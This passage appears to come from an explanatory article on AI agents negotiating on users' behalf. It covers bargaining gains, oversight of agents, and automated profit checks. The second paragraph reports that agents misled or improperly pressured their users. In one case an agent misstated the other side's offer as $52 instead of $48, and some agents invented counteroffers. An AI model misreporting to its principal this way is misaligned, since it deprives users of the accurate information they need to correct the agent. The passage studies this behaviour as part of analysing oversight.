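The gains came mainly from games about a sum of money, including a 36% gain in a sale where the parties negotiated only the price. Agents made no significant gain in two games where the players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. Those games are closer to trading price against warranty. Some of the improvement may have come from the simulated user's bargaining ability. Agents based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0%, while agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra, the same model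 as the simulated user, gained 9.6%.

A principal can correct an agent only if the agent reports accurately what is happening. The users in this experiment couldn't see the messages between the agents. According to Pan and colleagues, agents misled or improperly pressured their users in 14.3% of the games. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48, and others reported counteroffers they hadn't sent. The agents' misconduct towards the other side also roughly doubled when a user was present. None of this misconduct was correlated with the payouts, so a good result doesn't show that the agent was honest.

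Showing the manager the actual offers would prevent many of these errors, but the manager would still have to recognise a bad deal. In Anthropic's market, people with weaker agents generally didn't notice they were getting worse prices.

Software can make some of the checks instead. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. They recommend checking the profit automatically before a weaker model signs anything. This is easy when a formula gives the profit. For the van, software could reject $14,000 with a 12-month warranty, because another dealer offers 24 months at the same price. But to decide whether $12,000 with no warranty is better than that dealer's offer, the software would need the manager's judgment of whether a 24-month warranty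 is worth more than $2,000.
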